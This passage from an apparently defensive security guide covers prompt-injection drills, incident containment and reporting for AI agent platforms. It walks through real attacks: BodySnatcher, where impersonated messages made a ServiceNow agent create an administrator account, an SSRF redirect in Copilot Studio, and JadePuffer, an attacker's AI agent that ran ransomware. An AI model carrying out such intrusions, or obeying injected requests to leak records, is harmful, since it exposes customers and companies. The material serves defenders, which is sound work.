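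| Quarantine the agent | All use of the agent | Staff lose it in Teams too | Conversations in progress |
| Remove the Teams channel | Chats in Teams, but not incoming email | Staff lose access | The channel's settings, unless someone notes them first |
| Revoke the database connection | Every lookup through that connection | Anything else the maker built on it | Details of who set it up and when |
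| Sign the maker out everywhere | An intruder in the maker's account | The maker's other work | Little, but a stored connection may keep working |
| Delete the agent | Everything | Everything | The settings, and possibly the transcripts |

Quarantine is usually the best way to stop the whole agent, because an administrator can reverse it. According to Microsoft, people can still see a quarantined agent but can't use it. Only a global, AI or Power Platform administrator can quarantine an agent, and they must do it through a programming interface. They need the agent's ID, its environment's ID and a registered application with the right permission, so the company has to prepare these in advance.

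When an administrator quarantines a chatbot from the first version of the product, the interface reports success but the chatbot stays available. Microsoft's page also doesn't mention event triggers. A test chat message will show whether the agent still responds, and a test email will show whether its triggers still fire.

*From architecture to action* (2026), an independent set of checklists for Microsoft products, recommends unpublishing a suspect agent from all its channels, which it describes as stopping every user interaction immediately. That would suit an agent people reach by chat, but the support-desk agent would probably keep answering email. Some containment changes take effect only when someone republishes the agent, which also releases any unfinished edits the maker has saved.

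If the maker's account may have been stolen, the same checklist also calls for ending the maker's sessions, then checking whether anyone has added a new credential or owner to the agent's application in Entra. In this exercise the attacker never had the account, so the teams don't change the account or the database connection. Two of the maker's reports depend on that connection.

In the drill, the blue team has the settings by 11:06 and switches off the trigger at 11:09. It then spends twelve minutes finding an administrator with the right role. The quarantine takes effect at 11:21, and by 11:23 a test email and a chat message have both gone unanswered.

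### Building the timeline

The timeline for the earliest leak draws on four sources.

| Time (UTC) | Source | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 10:07:02 | Inbox | An email from customer A arrived |
| 10:07:04 | Transcript | The orchestrator planned two lookups and a reply |
| 10:07:07 | Database log, as 11:07:07 local time | The maker's stand-in account opened customer A's record |
| 10:07:09 | Database log, as 11:07:09 local time | The same account opened customer B's record |
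| 10:07:14 | Transcript | The email tool ran with customer A's address |
| 10:07:15 | Mail sink | The reply arrived with customer B's canary |
| 10:37 | Dataverse | The transcript became readable |

An investigator who overlooked the time zone would place the lookups an hour after the reply and might clear the agent.

In June, Microsoft (2026) published an investigator's playbook for Microsoft 365 Copilot and Azure AI. The investigator first establishes who used the system, when and through which service, then works out what the system opened, and only then compares alerts with those findings. For agents, the investigator also checks what each one was authorised to reach and whether it used that access as expected. This order helps with the support desk, where there were no alerts to start from.

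TechInformed's *Microsoft playbook makes AI incident response a telemetry problem* highlights the playbook's caution that a flag for an attempt to bypass the model's rules is only a possible sign of attack. The support desk's customers never sign in, so the investigation has to start from the sender's address. Addresses can be forged, so the timeline should also include the mail system's authenticity checks.

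*From architecture to action* suggests in its checklists asking Microsoft's Security Copilot to summarise the incident. But the evidence contains the planted emails, and the Coalition for Secure AI warns that attackers can target AI analysis tools too. The team should run any such tool in an isolated environment that cannot send anything out.

### Deciding which data left

The copy could reach 2,000 records. The 30 emails were requests for 30 different customers' records. The database log shows that the agent opened nine of those records, and data from four of them appeared in its replies. The company would have to tell those four customers which fields had been disclosed, and the saved replies show this.

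It is harder to tell what happened to the other five records. The agent may have read them and left them out of its reply, or the data may have gone out some other way, such as inside a link. Here the saved replies are enough to find out, because the mail sink caught every message. In a live incident with gaps in the mail records, it is safer to assume that every record the agent opened for the attacker has leaked.

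The privacy staff need these numbers early, even if they are rough, because the EU's data protection law generally gives a company 72 hours after it learns of a personal data breach to notify the regulator. Other laws set different deadlines.

No real data leaked during the exercise, but the live agent had the same fault, and someone may already have exploited it. The blue team searches the live agent's last 30 days of transcripts for conversations in which the agent opened two customers' records. It finds eleven, of which ten come from couples and a wholesaler. The privacy staff take over the last one as a possible real incident.

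### Finding the same fault elsewhere

The fault comes from three settings combined: outsiders can start the agent, its lookup runs on a powerful account, and the model chooses which record to open. The blue team searches the company's 140 agents for that combination rather than for the word "support". Outside emails or forms can start six of the agents, and two of those six have all three settings. The team also checks older copies of the support-desk agent and everything else its maker built.

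If a reworded tool description had caused the leak, as in Microsoft's finance example, the search would cover every agent connected to that server.

Ready-made queries need checking before use. The response checklist in *From architecture to action* includes a query meant to find agents that have lost their sign-in requirement. The query keeps only the newest entry for each agent, then compares it with the entry before it, which belongs to a different agent, so it can flag an agent that never changed and miss one that did. It also searches a Defender table that Microsoft has since replaced.

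An administrator may want to block a connector for every agent at once. Pluto Security warns that live agents aren't automatically rechecked when a data policy changes, so the team has to confirm the block by sending a real request to each affected agent.

### Repairing the cause

The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends CAST, an accident analysis method that looks for causes across a whole system, not only in the part that failed. At the support desk, the model followed a stranger's request, but the company had also let the agent use one employee's account to serve everyone who wrote in. Nobody had reviewed the agent, and the person who wrote the alert rule had considered only bulk theft. Rewording the agent's instructions would not fix the shared account, the missing review or the narrow alert rule.

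Microsoft's *Agent Security Playbook* recommends running connectors on the end user's credentials, so that the logs tie each action to a person. That works for staff who ask the agent in Teams. Customers who email the agent have no account, so the company builds a separate lookup for them that runs on the agent's own account and uses the database limit from the tests.

The company also wants a second owner, in case the maker leaves. Microsoft lets administrators reassign a shared Copilot Studio agent in the Microsoft 365 admin center. Reassigning it might not replace the previous owner's stored connections, so somebody should check each tool afterwards.

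Before the trigger comes back on, staff answer the waiting emails by hand and move the planted ones out of the inbox. The agent then handles delivery questions for a week before it gets the customer lookup back.

### Measuring both teams

Both teams are scored on the same measures. If the red team earned a higher score for every undetected attack, it would have little reason to explain its methods to the blue team.

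| Measure | Definition | Result in the exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tests detected | Attacks that put an alert in the analysts' queue, divided by all attacks | 2 of 4, then 4 of 4 after the repairs |
| Time to detect | From the red team's action to that alert | 38 minutes for the bulk lookup, 17 hours for the sign-in change |
| Time to contain | From the alert, or from the red team's disclosure, until test messages get no answer | 23 minutes |
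| Share of faults still fixed | Repaired faults that pass the same test 30 days later | 3 of 4 |

Defender stopped the emails to another address, but the test counts as undetected because no analyst would have known about it. An attacker whose emails are blocked can keep trying, so the report should list prevention and detection separately.

Attacks that nobody detects have no detection time, so a team that catches the easy attacks quickly and misses the hard ones can have an excellent average. That average is misleading unless the share of attacks detected appears beside it. Here the average would be almost nine hours, which describes neither result. Time to contain has a similar weakness. The blue team needed 23 minutes from when it was told, but 76 minutes passed between the earliest leak and the end of the agent's replies.

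The exercise also included only four attacks. Even if they were a fair sample of what attackers do, detecting all four would be compatible with a true detection rate as low as 47 per cent. The figures are more useful for comparing this exercise with the next one that uses the same tests than for comparing the company with others.

The fault that came back after 30 days was the hidden alert. Somebody had reset the queue's filter.

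### Three reports

The maker, the administrator and the vendor need different things from the results.

| Reader | What the report contains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | What the agent did in plain words, which settings to change and why, and an ordinary question that should still work | The attack emails, and any suggestion of blame |
| Administrator | Agent and environment IDs, the account behind each tool, the timeline, the list of similar agents, an owner and a date for each repair, and the delay in finding someone who could quarantine the agent | Customers' data |
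| Vendor | Steps that reproduce the flaw, dates and times in UTC, conversation IDs, the model and harness, what an attacker could gain, and what the testers did not try | Real customer data, and faults in the company's own settings |

Every finding also needs its attack success rate and the number of attempts, so whoever runs the retest knows how many emails to send.

The company should report a fault to the vendor if it would remain even with well-chosen settings. The missing audit event qualifies, but the leak doesn't, because the company chose the open inbox and the powerful account. Datadog has already reported the same gap to Microsoft, but a fresh case with exact times is still useful because Microsoft's engineers said they couldn't reproduce it. It's less clear whether business wording that gets past Copilot Studio's built-in defences qualifies. Microsoft accepted such a report from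 Zenity in 2025, so it seems worth sending one and letting Microsoft decide, while the company repairs its own settings without waiting for an answer.

Testers should report a platform flaw to Microsoft as soon as they have proved it, without waiting for the final report, because other customers are exposed in the meantime. If the flaw is in an outside MCP server, they should also tell its operator. They can wait to publish the technique until there is a fix or an agreed date, though Pluto Security published mitigations while Microsoft was still considering its findings. Companies that want to warn others sooner can use the AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. It covers voluntary sharing of incident information by companies that build or adopt AI.

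## How does the method change on Salesforce, ServiceNow, n8n and Langflow?

An assessment follows the same steps on every platform, but each platform keeps its records in different places, and some companies run the software themselves. Salesforce runs Agentforce on its own servers, while ServiceNow customers can choose between ServiceNow's servers and their own. Many customers use their own servers to run n8n, which links programs into automatic workflows, and Langflow, a visual builder.

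### Where each platform keeps its records

In this table, "check" marks entries that describe how the product worked in 2025. Vendors change these details often, so a team should confirm them in a test copy.

| Question | Salesforce Agentforce | ServiceNow | n8n | Langflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the agent's definition? | Metadata in the customer's org, its own copy of Salesforce (check) | Records in the tables of the customer's instance | Workflows in n8n's database (check) | Flows in Langflow's database (check) |
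| How can a reviewer export it? | Salesforce's Metadata API or command-line tool (check) | As records (check), though customers can't open some built-in topics in the designer | One JSON file per workflow, with the names of credentials but not the secrets (check) | One JSON file per flow, which may include keys (check) |
| Whose permissions does it use? | Its own account if it serves customers, the employee's if it is internal (check) | By default, those of whoever started the conversation | The credentials that the maker stored in each step (check) | The keys in the flow or on the server |
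| Which logs record its steps? | Session traces, if someone turns them on (check) | Conversation logs, execution plans and transaction logs | Execution history with each step's input and output, if the company saves it (check) | Message history, and traces if the company connects a tracing service (check) |
| Who patches the software? | Salesforce | ServiceNow for hosted instances, the customer for self-hosted ones | n8n for its cloud service (check), the customer for its own server | Whoever runs the server |

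It is unclear whether all four platforms store the model's stated reason for each step, as Copilot Studio's transcripts do. A tester can find out by running one test conversation on each.

Of the differences in the table, the credentials row changes the red team's work most. If the support desk rebuilt its agent in n8n, the login stored in the lookup step would determine which records the agent could open, no matter who wrote the email. A two-account test would give the junior and the senior user the same answer, so the team can skip it and compare the stored login's access with what each user may see. On Agentforce, a customer-facing agent can open only what its own account can. The team should also check who owns the domains on the trusted list, because data leaked through an expired one in ForcedLeak.

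Exported JSON files make it easy to compare an agent with a saved baseline. They may contain secrets, so the team should search each export for keys before putting it in a shared folder.

Finding the agents is harder on self-hosted tools. ServiceNow's AI Control Tower can list active agents that nobody has used for more than 90 days. No vendor has such a list of the n8n servers that employees have started on rented machines, so the blue team has to look for them by scanning the network, checking cloud invoices and asking departments.

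### BodySnatcher

ServiceNow agents run with the permissions of the person who starts the conversation, which protects data only if ServiceNow identifies that person correctly. In October 2025 Costello, whose second-order injection also targeted ServiceNow, found that a stranger could pass for an administrator by supplying the administrator's email address. The flaw, CVE-2025-12420, is known as BodySnatcher.

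It began in Virtual Agent, ServiceNow's older chatbot, which can hold conversations in Slack or Teams. Those programs pass each message to ServiceNow through an interface. A record called a provider tells ServiceNow how to check the program's password and which ServiceNow account belongs to the person writing. When ServiceNow introduced AI agents, it added new providers so that agents from other companies could contact its own. AppOmni found two faults in them:

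- ServiceNow had shipped the same password for these providers to every customer, and it never changed. Anyone who learned it could send messages to any customer with the providers switched on.
- The providers matched a sender to an account by email address alone. They didn't ask for the user's password or for a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone.

Together, the faults let an attacker who knew a user's email address hold a conversation as that user. A company's single sign-on and multi-factor authentication didn't prevent this, because the providers used neither.

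AppOmni calls the risk from the two faults alone "relatively minimal". Without an AI agent, the attacker could have messaged a human support worker in an administrator's name, perhaps to ask for a new account, but the reply would have gone to an address the attacker didn't control.

Costello then found a built-in topic whose purpose was to start AI agents, and the same interface accepted requests for it. The agent didn't have to be available in any channel. It only had to be active, and the impersonated user had to have permission to run it. ServiceNow's AI agents application came with an example called the Record management agent, which could create records in any table. The agent had the same ID in every customer's system, so one prepared attack could work against many companies. Costello demonstrated it as follows:

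1. Costello sent a message in an administrator's name, asking the agent to create a new user and give it the administrator's role.
2. The agent asked for confirmation, because its tool ran in supervised mode. Costello couldn't see the question, but waited eight to ten seconds and sent a message telling the agent to proceed.
3. The agent created the user and asked again before assigning the role. Costello sent the same approval.
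4. Costello reset the new user's password through the ordinary "Forgot Password?" page and signed in as an administrator.

This weakens the case for supervised mode, which AppOmni had recommended as a defense against second-order injection. The mode asks the person in the conversation for approval, and here that person was the attacker. An approval request protects the company only if it reaches the real user through another channel, such as a prompt in a session where the administrator has already signed in.

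AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025. Within a week, ServiceNow had replaced the shared password and removed the Record management agent. Self-hosted customers need at least version 5.1.18 or 5.2.19 of Now Assist AI Agents, and 3.15.2 or 4.0.4 of the Virtual Agent API. AppOmni says that cloud customers don't have to do anything, but ServiceNow is more cautious in the catalogue entry that MITRE (2026) published. ServiceNow updated hosted instances in October, but it also sent updates to "hosted customers with unique configurations" and recommends that anyone who hasn't applied one do so. Hosted customers can check the two version numbers to see whether they need an update. The flaw's severity score in the entry is 9.3 out of 10, and CISA listed no known exploitation in a note it added in January 2026.

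AppOmni calls BodySnatcher the most severe AI-driven vulnerability so far. That is hard to judge, and the catalogue entry describes it only as impersonation. The login faults were familiar, but the agent made it possible to use them to take over the whole system rather than only to send misleading messages.

The fix doesn't cover providers that a company built itself. AppOmni recommends requiring a second proof of identity whenever ServiceNow links an outside person to an account. This takes both a change to the linking type in the settings and a linking script that runs the check. AppOmni also recommends reviewing each new agent before it goes live, and switching off unused agents because BodySnatcher could start any active one.

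A red team can safely test a company's own providers on a test instance. It sends a message through each one using a test account's email address and checks whether ServiceNow requires further proof of identity before answering as that account.

Costello told TechInformed that conversation logs don't show whether someone impersonated the user, so the blue team can't rely on them. The transaction logs may show an unfamiliar IP address, and the new account may have an email address outside the company. A useful alert would fire whenever an agent creates a user or assigns an administrator's role. The analyst would then compare the IP address with the administrator's usual one.

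### The ServiceNow flaws of 2026

On 27 August 2026, ServiceNow disclosed four flaws that reading an agent's settings would not have revealed. Three of them are in the AI Platform, the layer on which ServiceNow builds its agents, according to Techzine's *ServiceNow patches four vulnerabilities in the Now Platform and AI Platform*.

| Flaw | What an attacker without an account could do, in certain circumstances | Score out of 10 |
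|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-18885 | Run code on the platform, and read or change data | 10 |
| CVE-2026-18886 | Create or change data and gain higher access | 10 |
| CVE-2026-74820 | Send commands to the instance's database | 10 |
| CVE-2026-6876 | Escape the sandbox that confines scripts, and run code | 8.7 in August |

The score for the sandbox escape comes from SecurityWeek's *ServiceNow Patches 3 Critical Code Injection Vulnerabilities*. OpenCVE's *CVE 2026 6876* (2026) gives it a score of 10, so ServiceNow may have raised the score since. The flaw needs no login and belongs in the same urgent group as the others with either score.

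ServiceNow said of CVE-2026-18885 that it had updated hosted instances, had given the update to partners and self-hosted customers, and knew of no malicious exploitation (MITRE, *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in GraphQL Composite Data API*, 2026). Jason Brown of the security company iCOUNTER told SecurityWeek that many organisations with their own ServiceNow servers take weeks to apply such a patch.

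Defenders may have little time to respond to such flaws. ServiceNow announced patches for CVE-2026-6875, another sandbox escape, on 14 July, and by 20 July the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *ServiceNow security advisory (AV26-693)* (2026) included an update about reports of attacks. The advisory relies on open-source reporting, and SecurityWeek's *Exploitation of ServiceNow Vulnerability Seen Days After Disclosure* also describes the exploitation as reported, so the evidence is weaker than a confirmed break-in.

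For flaws like these, the assessor should record the exact version of the instance and compare it with ServiceNow's list of fixed releases. Trying the attack on a live system would add risk, and the company would learn little more from it.

Other weaknesses depend on roles that the customer assigns. On 30 November 2026 the security company Varonis described two ways for a user who isn't an administrator to take over an administrator's session, according to HeadTopics' Japanese summary, *Varonis報告：ServiceNow AI Platformの深刻なセッション乗っ取り脆弱性*. A user with the roles `template_editor` and `itil` could hide a script in a template for support tickets, and the script ran in the session of whoever applied the template. A user with the role `sn_nowassist_admin` could attach a script to a Now Assist button, such as one that generates a summary, and the person who clicked it saw nothing unusual.

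Both routes resemble second-order injection, but neither requires manipulating a language model. The logs show the attacker's actions under the victim's name. ServiceNow fixed the sandbox bypass, CVE-2026-125288, and reported no evidence of exploitation. Varonis says that a template can still read a lot of information about the person who applies it, which ServiceNow considers intended behavior. Until that changes, a review should treat holders of these roles almost as administrators.

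### Requests to internal servers

The Copilot Studio platform once had a server-side request forgery flaw that a tester could reach through an ordinary topic. In this attack, an attacker makes someone else's server send a web request, usually to an address on that server's private network. Agent-building platforms are an obvious target for this attack because makers can often choose the address that a step contacts.

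In 2024, researchers at Tenable did this in Copilot Studio. Microsoft already blocked requests to private addresses, so they sent the request to their own server, which replied with a redirect to a private address, and Copilot Studio followed it. This let them reach the metadata service, where a cloud server gets its access tokens, and they used a token from it to reach an internal Microsoft database. They found no other customer's data immediately accessible, but customers shared the infrastructure, so further damage could have affected several of them. Microsoft fixed the flaw, CVE-2024-38206, on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

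Two years later, Microsoft's checks blocked all of the more than twenty such attempts in Pluto's tests. This suggests that Microsoft has closed the known routes, but it doesn't rule out a new one. A redirect is still worth including in any later test because it worked before.

A company that hosts n8n or Langflow doesn't get Microsoft's protection. A step that fetches a web page does so from the company's server, which may be able to reach databases and administration pages that aren't exposed to the internet. The red team can put a canary page on an internal address and have a test workflow fetch it. If the workflow retrieves the page, the company needs a firewall rule or a list of permitted destinations on that server.

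### When the company runs the server

When a company hosts the tool, it takes on the vendor's share of the responsibility. It can authorise most of the testing itself, although a cloud provider that rents out the machine may have its own rules. The assessment then also covers server patches, internet exposure, stored credentials and steps that run code.

The patch check starts with the version number, as on ServiceNow, but the organization has to install the update itself. The team should also find out who receives the vendor's security notices, since the maker who started the server may have left.

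To check exposure, the team tries to open the workflow editor from outside the company's network. The support desk needs a public address only if an outside service starts its workflow, and even then the editor can stay private. An attack on Node-RED, a similar tool for building automations in factories and homes, shows why keeping it private matters. Help Net Security's *Attackers exploit critical Node-RED flaw to deploy Linux bot and backdoors (CVE-2026-58115)* (2026) describes how the security company VulnCheck caught an attacker on a decoy server on 30 October. The attacker sent a complete workflow that started itself, downloaded a program and ran it. Both steps in the workflow come with Node-RED, and instances that didn't require an administrator login were vulnerable. The same address had tried to exploit the flaw 16 times by 1 November, and VulnCheck regards the activity as opportunistic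 scanning.

n8n encrypts the credentials it stores, but an attacker who controls the server can usually take the key as well, and then use the credentials to get into other systems. In January 2026, researchers at the security company Cyera described a flaw that gave attackers this control (CVE-2026-21858, with a score of 10). Through a public form, a stranger could read files on an n8n server, collect the secrets that protect its logins, sign in as its administrator and run commands. Version 1.121.0 had fixed the flaw in November 2025. The reviewer should list every credential on the server and what each one gives access to. With little effort, the blue team can also plant a fake credential, or canary, that raises an alert when somebody uses it.

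The last addition is code, because many visual builders have a step that runs a script or a command, so anyone who can edit a workflow may be able to control the server. Langflow has a setting that disables custom components, but IBM's advisory of 24 August 2026 included a flaw that let a signed-in user bypass it, according to Security NEXT's *「Langflow」に複数の深刻な脆弱性* (2026). Another flaw in the advisory let strangers run code through an agent that a company had opened to other agents without requiring sign-in. It seems safest to treat everyone who can edit flows as able to run commands, and to block the server from reaching systems that the agents don't need.

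### Attacks on Langflow

Attackers have regularly exploited such flaws in Langflow. CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities had six Langflow entries in late August, according to CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026). Intruder's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025) and GCVE (2026) give the dates of two of them. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Critical Vulnerability in Langflow* (2026) warned of attacks through a third flaw, and The Stack's *langflow instances are getting exploited again* reported on a fourth. The table adds two more, one covered in The Hacker News' *CISA Flags Langflow RCE, Tomcat, and N-central Flaws as Actively Exploited* (2026) and one in Arghire's *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (2026).

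| Flaw | What an attacker could do | Fix | Evidence of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3248 | Run code without signing in | Version 1.3.0 | In CISA's catalogue since 5 May 2025, per Intruder |
| CVE-2025-34291 | Run code and take over the server | December 2025 | Singapore's alert of 29 May 2026 |
| CVE-2026-33017 | Run code without signing in | Not established | In CISA's catalogue since 25 March 2026, per GCVE |
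| CVE-2026-5027 | Write files anywhere on the server | Version 1.9.0 | Attacks in 2026, per The Stack |
| CVE-2026-33497 | Read files, including the key that signs logins | Version 1.7.1 | Requests from 275 addresses in August 2026, per CrowdSec |
| CVE-2026-9198 | Run code on a default installation | Version 1.10.1, July 2026 | In CISA's catalogue since August 2026, per The Hacker News |
| CVE-2026-0768 | Run Python code without signing in | Not established | Attacks by 1 September 2026, per Arghire |

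The evidence varies in strength. CrowdSec counted addresses that sent matching requests, which shows attempted break-ins, not successful ones. The list isn't final, since eSecurity Planet's *Critical Langflow Flaw Under Attack* (2026) reported more exploitation attempts in October.

An attacker who has copied the key exposed by CVE-2026-33497 might still be able to forge logins after a customer updates, so CrowdSec advises customers to upgrade first and then replace the key. The same applies to any credential that was on a server while it had a flaw of this kind.

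Customers can also be left exposed when developers are slow to fix flaws. The Stack says Langflow's maintainers took six months to acknowledge and fix the file-writing flaw that Tenable reported in January. The delay may have been shorter, because The Stack says version 1.9.0 fixed the flaw, and CrowdSec dates that version to 14 April. Until a fix is released, customers can protect themselves only by keeping the server off the internet.

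Customers often have some time to patch after a fix is released, but they can't count on it. CrowdSec saw the first attempt to exploit CVE-2026-33497 on 19 August, 37 days after someone added a test for it to a public scanning tool. A company that patches monthly would have been in time for that flaw, but could have been too late for the ServiceNow flaw of July, where attacks were reported within six days.

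### JadePuffer

Sysdig, a cloud security company, traced one attack from a Langflow break-in to a ransom demand. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) calls it the first documented ransomware operation that a language model ran from start to finish. The AI agent belonged to the attacker. It got in through the Langflow server, and the attack did not use prompt injection against any agent the victim had built.

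The attack began with CVE-2025-3248, which Langflow had fixed more than a year before Sysdig published its account on 1 July 2026. It continued in these steps:

1. The attacking agent searched the Langflow server for keys to AI services and cloud accounts, cryptocurrency wallets and database passwords. It copied Langflow's own database, which held more credentials and user records.
2. It scanned the internal network, found a file store that still had its default password, and took another set of keys from a file there.
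3. It set up a task that contacted the attacker's server every 30 minutes.
4. It connected to a different target, an internet-facing production server with a database and a service that stores other programs' settings. It already had the database's main password. Sysdig doesn't know where that came from.
5. It created an administrator account on the settings service. When the login failed, it sent a working repair 31 seconds later.
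6. It encrypted 1,342 stored settings, deleted the originals and left a ransom note. It then went on to delete whole databases.

The victim couldn't have recovered the settings by paying, because the agent had generated a random encryption key, displayed it once and never saved or sent it. According to a comment in its code, the agent had already backed up the databases elsewhere, but Sysdig found no evidence of a copy.

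Clark bases the claim that a model was in control on the speed of the corrections, more than 600 purposeful commands in a short time, and comments that explained each choice, including which databases were most valuable. The agent also acted on plain-language text it found on a target. This is strong evidence that a model wrote and adjusted the commands, but it doesn't show how much a person had planned beforehand, because Sysdig never saw the agent's instructions. The model may have repeated the Bitcoin address in the ransom note from memory, since it appears as an example throughout Bitcoin's documentation, but the address also belongs to a working wallet.

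Some of Clark's wording, such as a file saved "inside the jail", suggests that the Langflow server was a decoy, although Clark doesn't say so. If it was, the keys from steps 1 and 2 may have been bait, and the damage to the production server is what matters to a victim. Sysdig reconstructed that damage from the commands it captured.

The attack needed no new technique, and ordinary measures would have blocked much of it. Clark recommends updating Langflow, keeping its code-checking page off the internet, removing cloud and AI keys from the server's environment, and limiting where the server can connect. Limiting connections would have stopped the half-hourly contact and made it harder to use the server against the second target. A red team can test this limit by running a harmless script on the copy that tries to reach an outside address the team controls.

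Defenders can also use the model's tendency to read everything. A blue team could leave a note on a server that points to a fake credential. A scanner that looks only for known patterns may skip the note, while an attacker's agent may read it, try the credential and set off an alert.

In a follow-up, Sysdig reported that JadePuffer had returned with ransomware meant to destroy trained AI models, which can cost more than $500,000 to produce. If a Langflow server holds or can reach such models, they need backups that the server can't access.

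Restrictive settings can stop an AI attacker as well. The Hacker News describes a campaign in which a Chinese-speaking attacker used an agent running on a DeepSeek model to choose and attack targets. The agent tried CVE-2026-33017 on a Langflow server and failed because of the server's configuration. It then researched other weaknesses by itself, including flaws in n8n. The article doesn't report whether any n8n attack succeeded. A company that runs both tools on one network should assess them together, since an attacker's agent can switch between them within minutes.
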